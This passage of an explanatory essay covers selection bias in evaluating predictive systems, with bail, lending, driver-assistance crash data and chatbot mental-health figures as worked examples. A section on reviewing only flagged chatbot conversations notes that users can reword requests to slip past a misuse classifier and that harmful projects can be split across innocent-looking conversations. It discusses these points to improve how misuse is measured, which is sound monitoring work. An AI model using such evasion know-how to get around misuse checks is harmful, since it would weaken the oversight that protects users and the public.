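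A common repair gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones, which requires overlap between the two groups. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), it is rarely reasonable to assume such overlap, since people whom every judge would jail never appear in the labelled data.

### What the records can establish alone

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those (10%) fail to appear. If the judge had released everyone, the other 300 would have added between 0 and 300 failures, so the overall rate would have been between 7% and 37%. The width of that range, 30 percentage points, equals the share of defendants jailed, so it would be the same for a million defendants if the judge jailed the same share.

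Assumptions about the detained defendants can narrow the range:

| Assumption about the 300 detained | Failures among them | Rate if everyone were released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 300 | 7% to 37% |
| At least as risky as the released | 30 to 300 | 10% to 37% |
| At least as risky, but at most twice as risky | 30 to 60 | 10% to 13% |
| Exactly as risky | 30 | 10% |

If the judge was good at spotting risk, perhaps 40% of the detained defendants would have failed to appear. The true rate would then be 19%, which is outside the ranges in the bottom two rows. An analyst could not detect this error from the records of released defendants, and the incorrect ranges would look more precise than the correct ones.

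### Contraction

Some judges release more people than others, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use this to recover some of the missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases at random, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, even in respects that no file mentions. Suppose a second, more lenient judge in the same court released 900 of another 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them failed to appear. The method, called contraction, compares a model with the stricter judge as follows:

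1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what all of them did.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Treat the riskiest 200 as if they had gone to jail. This leaves 700 released, the same number as for the strict judge.
4. Count the recorded failures among the 700 and compare them with the strict judge's 70.

If 80 of the 200 had failed to appear, 40 failures would remain. Using the model would have prevented 30 failures without jailing more people. Nobody has to guess an outcome, because the rule only adds detentions to those the lenient judge had already ordered. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

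Contraction can't evaluate a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge did, and its estimate is noisy if that judge heard few cases. It also evaluates the judge and the model together, since the lenient judge chose 100 of the people to detain and the model chose the other 200. The judge may have had good reasons that weren't in the model's data. If the model ranked all 1,000 defendants by itself, its 700 releases might include 60 people the lenient judge jailed, whose outcomes are unknown. If 34 of the other 640 failed to appear, the total could be anywhere from 34 to 94, a range that includes the strict judge's 70. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) makes the general point that contraction returns a single value from a range of failure rates that all fit the data.

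Random assignment also narrows the earlier bounds. The lenient judge's records imply that between 12% and 22% of defendants would fail to appear if released. Apart from chance differences, the same must be true of the strict judge's defendants, for whom the earlier range was 7% to 37%. The narrower range requires no assumption about how either judge chose whom to jail.

### The New York bail study

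*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, which the study counts as a crime, and tested it on cases left out of the training data. Because cases were assigned to judges nearly at random, the researchers could compare stricter judges with a rule that started with the defendants whom lenient judges released and jailed those with the highest predicted risk.

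The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model ranked all defendants. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the court with 1,000 defendants, the largest reductions would mean about 53 failures instead of 70, or about 174 people in jail instead of 300. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

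These figures need stronger assumptions than contraction does, because the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed. The study had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. It also tried other assumptions about how much riskier the jailed defendants might be. That is the right check, but the data can't show which assumption is correct.

A lower failure rate would not prove that the judges had predicted badly, either. Judges may care about outcomes that the model ignores, and Kleinberg and colleagues mention violent crime and racial inequity. A later report on New York judges (UChicago Crime Lab, 2024) gives the example of a judge who is more lenient towards young defendants or those with unusual family circumstances. Such a judge might knowingly accept a higher risk. The report defines a decision as a systematic prediction mistake only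 when it is driven by a wrong estimate of risk and not by the judge's preferences.

Contraction also does not by itself identify which of the strict judge's decisions were mistakes. The two judges may disagree about who is dangerous, so the strict judge did not necessarily jail the same people as the lenient one plus 200 others chosen badly. Rambachan and colleagues consider it particularly unlikely that judges differ only in how strict they are. This objection does not affect the comparison of total failures, which depends on random assignment and not on the judges agreeing.

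*Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a trial of algorithmic recommendations to judges, uses "release" to mean a decision not to require cash bail, and notes that the defendant doesn't always go free. An analyst who assumes that all these defendants went free will count some as reliable who had no chance to miss their trial. The paper also distinguishes between decisions made by a human alone, by a human with AI, and by AI alone. The New York simulation compared human-alone decisions with AI-alone decisions, but a real court would probably let judges override the model.

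### Putting limits on a model's error

Later methods report a range and state the assumption behind it. Rambachan and colleagues start from an identity that holds for any group of people with the same recorded details:

rate if all were released = rate among the released + share detained × gap

The gap is the failure rate the detained would have had if released, minus the rate among those who were released. In the bail example it could be anything from −10 to +90 percentage points, which again puts the overall failure rate between 7% (10 − 3) and 37% (10 + 27). An analyst can limit the gap by assuming, for example, that the detained are at most twice as risky as the released. Other evidence can supply a limit, such as differences between judges or, for a bank, whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card. The method then uses the limit to calculate bounds on measures such as the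 AUC.

Rambachan and colleagues tried this on 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third had led to a loan, partly because some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps after finding a better one. If applicants without a loan were just as likely to default as similar people with one, the AUC of a simple credit score was 0.637. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely, the AUC was between 0.575, which is not much better than chance, and 0.705.

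Some conclusions were more robust. The score's mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes. To explain this difference away, someone would have to argue that applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with one. Because this assumption is stated, people who know the loan market can at least debate whether it is plausible.

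Missing outcomes can also affect whether a system complies with the law. Liu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and that a company could misjudge its system's accuracy by checking only the outcomes it observed. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, their method can still sometimes show from the available data that an existing algorithm does not offer the best trade-off. They then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

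*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates how badly a model might perform on patients unlike those in its data. In simulations, simpler methods severely underestimated the possible error, so a hospital that relied on them could confidently adopt a poor model.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which two models have the same error rate on recorded cases but can have very different error rates overall. Outcomes are recorded for a quarter of cases, and half of those outcomes are positive. One model always predicts "yes" and the other always predicts "no", so each is wrong in half of the recorded cases. If all the unrecorded outcomes are negative, the "no" model is wrong in 12.5% of all cases and the "yes" model in 87.5%. If they are all positive, the two error rates are swapped.

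Mansouri limits the odds of the outcome instead of its probability. In the bail example, the odds of failing to appear among the released are 1 to 9. If the odds among the detained were between half and twice those odds, the rate of failing to appear if everyone were released would be between 8.6% and 12.5%. As with the other methods, this range is only as reliable as the chosen limit.

When the hidden outcomes are recorded somewhere else, it is better to find them. For instance, a hospital that doesn't know what happened to patients who later went elsewhere could link its records to those of other hospitals. Mansouri's method picks the cases where finding the outcome would remove the most uncertainty about a model's large errors per unit of cost. Mansouri tested it on loans with known repayments, after hiding some of them. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes with this method removed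 a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while recovering the same share at random removed 16%.

### Reviewing only flagged conversations

Monitoring a chatbot for misuse can create the same problem. Suppose an AI company has a million conversations, an automated classifier flags 1,000 of them, and staff review only those.

| | Misuse | No misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
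| Not flagged | unknown | unknown | 999,000 |

The company can report that 80% of its flags are correct (the positive predictive value), but not what share of misuse the classifier catches. That share would be 80% if the classifier missed 200 cases and 10% if it missed 7,200, and the reviews would look identical either way.

A fall in confirmed misuse is just as ambiguous. If users learn to word their requests so that the classifier misses them, confirmed cases might drop from 800 to 400 while total misuse stays the same. Retraining the classifier only on reviewed flags would not correct this, for much the same reason that police records can't reveal crime in places without patrols.

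A reviewer can still recover the missing label for an unflagged conversation by reading it, if the company has kept it and its privacy rules allow. Whether the conversation contains misuse doesn't depend on the decision to flag it. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish outcomes like this from those that do depend on the decision. For example, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

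The company therefore needs to review a random sample of unflagged conversations, and because misuse is rare, the sample has to be large. If reviewers read 1,000 and find no misuse, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misuse is about 0.3%, or 3,000 missed cases, so the classifier might be catching only 21% of misuse. If they read 10,000 and find two cases, the best estimate is 200 missed cases, with a 95% interval from about 24 to 720. That interval puts the share of misuse caught between 53% and 97%.

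Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading a larger share of the conversations that the classifier scored just below its threshold. If they read a random one in ten of these and find 15 cases of misuse, the estimate for that group is 150 cases. They still need a random sample of the low-scoring conversations, since the classifier may give a new kind of misuse a very low score. If someone spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking conversations, a reviewer who reads only one will probably miss it too, so the company would also have to sample whole accounts.

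## Who uses the system, where and when: evidence from driving

A carmaker can record every crash and still misjudge its driver-assistance system, because drivers decide where and when to switch it on. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, so cars crash 20 times per 100 million miles on highways and 80 times in cities whether it is on or off. The only difference between driving with it on and driving with it off is that drivers use it mostly on highways.

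| | Highway share of miles | Highway crash rate | City crash rate | Overall crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving | 90% | 20 | 80 | 26 |
| Manual driving | 40% | 20 | 80 | 56 |

People have avoided using the system in cities, where all driving is more dangerous. That alone makes the system appear to cut crashes by 54%, from 56 to 26 per 100 million miles. Road type is a confounder here, as case difficulty was in the hospital example.

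The usual remedy is standardisation, which applies the crash rates of both modes to a single road mix:

standardised rate = (highway share × highway rate) + (city share × city rate)

With the road mix of manual driving, the assisted rate becomes (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 80) = 56, and the difference disappears.

The choice of mix matters if a system works better on some roads than on others. If this system halved highway crashes but did nothing in cities, it would prevent 35% of crashes on the roads where people now use it (17 instead of 26). It would prevent only 7% if people also used it for all the miles they now drive manually (52 instead of 56). A government deciding whether to make the system compulsory would need the 7% figure.

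### Tesla's Autopilot figures

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot. It gave no mileage or crash counts and did not separate highways from other roads. Goodall (2023) tried to adjust these figures for road type in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. Before adjustment, the crash rate with Autopilot averaged 43% lower over 11 quarters than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

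Goodall had to take the missing information from two other studies. One tracked 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, mostly around Boston. In that study, 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the manual miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways. The other study recorded about 3,500 American drivers between 2012 and 2014. They crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

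In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Teslas on Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If the ratio of 2.01 also holds for Autopilot, its rate was 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Americans in the larger study drove only 28% of their miles on freeways, and with that road mix the Autopilot rate rises to 38.6. The manual rate barely changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's rate is 22% lower than the manual rate instead of 51% lower. Over all 11 quarters, the average gap shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

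The result depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint. Goodall judged the closest match to be crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. Other choices lead to very different answers:

| Crashes used to compare road types | Rate off freeways ÷ rate on freeways | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate |
|---|---|---|
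| Airbag crashes, 2012–2014 study | 0.9 | 47% lower than manual |
| Severe or police-reportable crashes, 2012–2014 study | 2.0 | 10% lower |
| Major crashes in manually driven Teslas, 2025 | 3.5 | 34% higher |

The top row is based on only about nine crashes. The bottom row uses figures that Tesla released years later, with a stricter definition of a highway. Neither is clearly better than Goodall's choice, but the spread across the rows shows that readers could learn little about Autopilot's effect from Tesla's quarterly reports.

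Goodall also adjusted for age. Young drivers crash more, and in a survey of Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers. With a typical mix of ages, Tesla's reported crash rates would have been about 11% higher. The adjustment affects Tesla's comparison of its cars with other cars, but not the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall had no separate age data for the two modes and assumed drivers' ages were the same in both.

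Drivers also choose when to use Autopilot within a single trip. Goodall points out that they often turn it off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, and that these maneuvers are riskier than staying in lane. Adjusting for road type doesn't correct for this.

*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared archived copies of Tesla's website and found that the company had revised its past crash rates in January 2023. Tesla said it had found duplicate crashes, invalid mileage records and events in which no restraint had deployed. The Autopilot rates fell by 3.6% on average, but the manual rates changed far more.

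Tesla had given separate crash rates for manual driving with and without active safety features. For the first quarter of 2021, these were 48.8 and 102.2 crashes per 100 million miles. The revised reports combined them into a single rate of 101.6, which would make sense only if nearly all manual driving was done without the safety features. But Teslas switch on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive. The revised figures increased Autopilot's apparent advantage in that quarter from 51% to 79%.

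In eight of the 11 quarters, the combined rate was higher than both original rates, which cannot happen unless the underlying crash or mileage counts also changed. Goodall suggests that Tesla may have classified safety features in an unexpected way or left out some crashes, but could not determine which. Goodall has been a paid expert witness for people suing Tesla, although anyone can check the arithmetic.

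### Tesla's evidence for European regulators

Tesla has since compiled much more detailed evidence to support European approval of FSD, its newer supervised system. It compares 1.9 billion miles on FSD with 25 billion miles of manual driving in Teslas with active safety features, all in North America between January and October 2025. A crash counts as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset.

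| Road | Major crashes per million miles, manual | Major crashes per million miles, FSD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower |
| Urban collectors (busier town streets) | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower |
| Local access roads | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower |

Across all roads, FSD's rate is 61% lower than the rate for manual driving. But highways make up 63% of the FSD miles and only 46% of the manual miles. If both rates are weighted by the manual road mix, FSD's is 48% lower. Most of the gap remains after adjusting for road type, unlike in the Autopilot figures.

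Other differences could still explain part of it. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, such as the number of difficult turns on a route. It says readers should interpret the comparisons as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 30% of manual miles on urban collectors are in difficult conditions, with 1.6 major crashes per million miles, and that the rate for the other 70% is 0.4. This gives the manual rate of 0.76 in the table. If FSD had no effect but only 10% of its miles were in difficult conditions, its rate would be 0.52, or 32% lower. If none were, its rate would be 0.40, still slightly above the 0.383 that Tesla recorded.

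Under these assumptions, selection into use could explain much, but not quite all, of the difference. A stronger risk factor, or several together, could explain the rest. Tesla says it cannot yet break down its fleet data by these conditions.

FSD's figures also come from newer cars on average, because they include only vehicles with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group includes cars with any hardware. Tesla avoids this problem in a separate study of lane changes, which compares FSD with manual driving in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had all enabled FSD. On highways, it recorded eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99% lower rate with FSD. Software alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference, as drivers may make the hardest lane changes themselves, such as squeezing into a gap in heavy traffic.

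All these figures are for FSD with a driver supervising it, so they don't measure how often it would crash without supervision. The window for attributing a crash to FSD is still five seconds.

European regulators also have to judge whether American results apply to European roads. On highways, FSD in North America had 0.118 major crashes per million miles, almost the same as the 0.117 for manually driven Teslas in Europe. FSD might still help in Europe, since European roads are generally safer, but the American percentages may not apply there.

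Tesla's engineers also drove about a million miles with FSD in Europe, and Tesla observed no collisions due to the system's performance. Ordinary European Tesla drivers would be expected to have only about one collision, major or minor, over that distance, so observing none is weak evidence of the system's safety, especially as trained staff were supervising it.

### Unlike crashes, older cars and lost data

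Tesla publicly claims much more for FSD's safety than its road-by-road figures show. In their June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office, the senators cite company leaders who said that FSD is "10x safer" than a human driver. Drawing on a May 2026 Reuters investigation, they object to several of the comparisons behind such claims.

One objection is that Tesla compared airbag crashes in its own cars with federal figures for crashes that required a tow, which include many less severe crashes. Suppose Teslas and other cars both have 10 airbag crashes and 25 tow-away crashes per 100 million miles. Comparing 10 with 25 would make Teslas look 60% safer when they are no safer. The senators point out that federal data on airbag crashes were available.

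Another objection is that Tesla compared its cars with the average vehicle on US roads, which is much older and has fewer safety features. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a slide in which Tesla made a similar claim to European regulators, that cars using FSD travel over seven times farther between crashes than the average US driver. Such figures helped Tesla win approval in the Netherlands, according to *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (The News International, 2026).

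The detailed comparison with manually driven Teslas avoids the problem of differing crash definitions because it uses the same definition for both groups. It also largely avoids the problem of older cars, although the hardware still differs. But the same document reports crash reductions of 71% to 90% by comparing FSD with early Teslas that lack active safety features, which it presents as representative of the average vehicle. Much of that reduction is not due to FSD, since on highways, people manually driving Teslas with active safety features already had 67% fewer major crashes per mile than people driving the early models.

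The senators also worry about lost data. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically over a mobile connection, so Tesla may receive nothing if a crash destroys the communication equipment. The letter says this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

The effect of missing crashes depends on the comparison. If Tesla misses 10% of crashes both with and without FSD, both rates are too low but the percentage difference between them is correct. If it compares its incomplete count with police records, its cars' crash rate looks 10% lower than it should. The newer analysis is therefore less vulnerable, but it would still be biased if FSD crashes were more likely than manual ones to go unreported. Tesla checked its records with the Dutch vehicle authority, partly by confirming crashes against the data that cars had sent. That check can't reveal a crash for which no data arrived, but comparing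 Tesla's records with police reports or insurance claims might.

### Crash reports without mileage

Outsiders could test such claims more easily if they knew how far the cars had driven. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive, so its database has the same gap as the FDA's database for medical devices. NHTSA describes the crash reports as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies.

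The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, has studied crashes involving self-driving cars. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) identified 89 crashes involving Waymo's cars between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. It found 50 for Cruise, another robotaxi company, and ten for Zoox. Only Waymo published its mileage, so the counts for the other two companies can't be converted into crash rates. Cruise's 50 crashes would amount to one per million miles if its cars had driven 50 million miles, but ten per million if they had driven five million.

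Rising crash counts are just as hard to interpret. Motorhead (2026) reports in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance rose in a year by 186% off highways and 160% on highways. Motorhead argues that safety has deteriorated because crashes grew faster than miles, but also notes that the share of FSD miles off highways rose from 36% to 42%. At the crash rates in Tesla's 2025 data, that change would raise the overall rate by about 7% even if safety on each kind of road stayed the same. Critics can therefore mistake a change in road mix for a change in safety as easily as manufacturers can, though a much larger rise in crashes per mile would need another explanation.

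### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's driverless cars are easier to evaluate because no driver can catch the car's errors or switch the system off when conditions get difficult. But the company still decides where and when its cars operate, so a fair comparison needs human drivers in similar places.

Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, calculated human crash rates to compare with those of self-driving vehicles. All of them work for Waymo, but they used public crash and mileage data that others can check. They included only passenger vehicles and separated freeways from other streets in each area. On freeways, vehicles in Atlanta had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, nearly 3.5 times the Phoenix rate of 0.7. A fleet in Phoenix could therefore look very safe against a national average without being any safer than other vehicles there.

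They also warn against mixing up crashes and crashed vehicles. If human drivers have 100 two-car crashes in 100 million miles, the rate per million miles is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Analysts usually count a robotaxi company's crashes by vehicle, so a robotaxi as safe as those drivers would have a rate of two. It would look twice as dangerous if compared with the human rate of one crash.

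IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 200. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

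The biggest uncertainty is which crashes to count. Until a rule change in 2025, Waymo had to report even minor contacts, while about half of all crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. IIHS therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each self-driving crash, and kept only 22%. If it dismissed too many, Waymo looks safer than it is. But human drivers often fail to report crashes that meet the legal threshold, which makes the human crash rate too low and Waymo look less safe than it is.

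A second analysis of the same federal reports suggests how much this judgement matters. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply written rules to companies' descriptions of their crashes. The model classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, whereas IIHS had classified 21.6% of a comparable set that way. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion gives about 79, which lowers the reduction from 68% to 60%. Jang also found that the descriptions sometimes omit facts recorded elsewhere in the report, such as an airbag deployment, so even the higher share may be too low.

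As Jang notes, a study of 7.1 million driverless miles by Waymo's own researchers found an injury crash rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, close to the 81% reduction that IIHS found over about 50 million miles. The Waymo study found a smaller reduction, 55%, in police-reported crashes. A later Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The agreement between the two injury results is reassuring, but both rely on crashes that Waymo itself reported to NHTSA.

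Some of the reduction in injuries may come from driverless cars often travelling without passengers. In Jang's data, 52% of crashes in driverless cars happened with no passenger aboard. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and in 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the car drives better or that a passenger is as much safer as the full gap suggests. Trips with passengers may also follow different routes from trips without them.

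The average human crash rate includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Goodall, cited by Scanlon and colleagues, estimated that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Compared with these drivers, IIHS's 68% reduction would shrink to about 52%. The average is the right comparison if robotaxis replace a cross-section of all driving, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful taxi driver would want the comparison with careful drivers.

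### Comparing types of crash

Jang's main method compares the kinds of crash that self-driving cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash, so it can include companies that publish no mileage. It uses crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers.

Two differences appeared under every definition Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For crashes with no other vehicle or person, such as hitting a pole, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In rear-end crashes, the self-driving car seldom hit the vehicle ahead.

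Single-vehicle crashes can become a smaller share of all crashes without becoming less frequent. Suppose human drivers have 20 single-vehicle crashes and 80 others over some distance. If driverless cars also have 20 over the same distance, but 300 others because people run into them more often, the single-vehicle share falls from 20% to 6%. A rise in other crashes can't be the main explanation for Waymo's smaller share, since IIHS found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. For companies that don't publish mileage, outsiders can't tell whether it is.

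Jang also found ways the federal data can mislead. One is that a tow usually indicates serious damage to an ordinary car, but robotaxi companies also tow cars that can't continue by themselves. Companies reported a tow of only the self-driving car in 791 crashes, and a tow of the other vehicle in 159. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seem to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If only tows of the other vehicle count, the sample contains no reversing crashes.

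Companies also label driverless operation differently. Waymo reports that its driverless cars had no operator, while Cruise reported a remote operator. An analyst who selects only crashes with no operator gets 455 from Waymo and one from another company, and may wrongly apply the results to the whole industry.

The companies' descriptions can also mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model's classification, based on the company's description, matched in only seven. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. Jang could not check the descriptions this way for crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path, so the finding about those crashes is less secure.

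### New service areas and rare deaths

Waymo's average reduction in crashes compared with human drivers can change when its service area does, even if the software stays the same. If human drivers crashed equally often in Phoenix and San Francisco, a fleet with 80% of its miles in Phoenix would have a combined reduction of about 68%, using IIHS's figures for the two cities. With its miles split equally, the reduction would be about 56%. Separate results for each city and type of road are more useful than one combined figure, but new areas start with few miles, so their margins of error are wide.

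Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, human drivers would have about three in 300 million miles, six times the distance that IIHS studied. A fleet twice as safe would have 1.5 on average, but would still have about a one in five chance of three or more. With so few crashes, we can't distinguish a fleet that halves deaths from one that has no effect on them.

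Data on less serious crashes can only partly substitute for data on fatal ones. Scanlon and colleagues found that fatal crashes more often than less serious ones involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles travelling in opposite directions. A car could therefore avoid most minor collisions and still do badly in the situations that kill people. Waymo's low rate of single-vehicle crashes is encouraging for this reason, but we can infer little from it about the other two kinds.

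## Whether chatbots cause distress or distressed people use chatbots

Some people talk to chatbots because they already feel lonely or depressed. So if a study finds more distress among chatbot users, the distress may have led them to use chatbots. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's mental health, and 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 are distressed. Suppose also that 30% of the distressed people use the chatbot, compared with 15% of the others.

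| | Use the chatbot | Don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 300 | 700 |
| Not distressed | 1,350 | 7,650 |
| Total | 1,650 | 8,350 |
| Share distressed | 18% | 8% |

Users are more than twice as likely as non-users to be distressed, although the chatbot has not caused any of their distress. If distressed people also chat for longer, heavy users will be more distressed than light users, so a link between the amount of use and distress would not show that chatbots cause distress either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic chatbot use correlates with mental health symptoms. Reverse causation, in which the symptoms lead to the problematic use, could produce that correlation.

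### Users who quit

Usage data can also hide harm, because the people a chatbot harms may stop using it. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot and 1,000 similar people don't, and 100 in each group are distressed. The chatbot then causes distress in another 100 users, and 120 of the 200 distressed users stop using it. A survey taken at that point would find distress in 80 of the 880 remaining users (about 9%) and 220 of the 1,120 non-users (about 20%), even though the chatbot caused distress in 100 people.

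| | Distressed | Total | Share distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started using it | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Everyone who never used it | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Current users | 80 | 880 | 9% |
| Current non-users, including those who quit | 220 | 1,120 | 20% |

The chatbot doubled the rate of distress, but it appears to have halved that rate when researchers compare current users with current non-users. The company's data would show distress among its users falling from 10% to 9%. To avoid this error, researchers have to follow everyone who started using the chatbot, including those who stopped.

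Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, did this with users of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters such as friends, mentors and romantic partners. They surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 no longer used chatbots, so data on current users alone would have left out about a quarter of the group.

Some participants did not return for the second survey, most of whom had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they acknowledge that no adjustment can remove bias from unrecorded reasons for leaving.

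### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The last column below converts its percentages to numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

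| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In the table's suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

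Because these signs are so rare, many of the flags may also be false alarms. If 0.05% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 other users would flag 0.07% of all users. About 43% of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

Even a perfect count would not show how much harm ChatGPT caused or prevented. People plan suicide and develop psychosis without chatbots, and no one knows how many of the 1.2 million would have been suicidal that week anyway. The 0.15% includes both people whom ChatGPT persuades to call a crisis line and people whom it encourages towards suicide. The figure could also rise because more people trust the chatbot enough to confide in it.

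The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning can fall even when their number does not. If ChatGPT gained 200 million users who only wanted help with homework, the share would fall from 0.15% to 0.12% without anyone being safer, because the number of people showing these signs would stay at 1.2 million.

A useful comparison would measure outcomes, such as suicide attempts or hospital admissions, in similar people with and without access to the chatbot. To judge a new safeguard, OpenAI could compare users who have it with similar users who don't. Comparing the 0.15% with a survey of the general population would not work, because ChatGPT's users don't represent that population. A survey also asks people directly about suicide, while OpenAI relies on inferences from what users type.

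OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. These estimates measure the model's responses against OpenAI's own standards and don't show whether users fared better. The clinicians who rated the responses also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

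### Following people over time

Researchers can check whether chatbot use comes before or after loneliness by surveying the same people repeatedly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found some evidence of both. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single-question measure. People who felt less socially connected, according to a broader and more stable measure, later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The analyses were exploratory, and the conclusion depends on which measure is used.

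Zhang and colleagues found no direct association between how intensively people used chatbots at the start and their well-being a year later, after accounting for their initial well-being and later use. But they found a small indirect association. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, when intensive users had lower well-being. One standard deviation more initial use (roughly the typical gap between a person and the average) was indirectly associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower.

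Although the study lasted a year, the second step of that route compares use and well-being from the same survey. People whose lives got worse during the year may have turned to chatbots more as a result, so reverse causation could explain the indirect association. It could also explain the finding that intensive users spent less time with other people, because the researchers measured that time only in the second survey.

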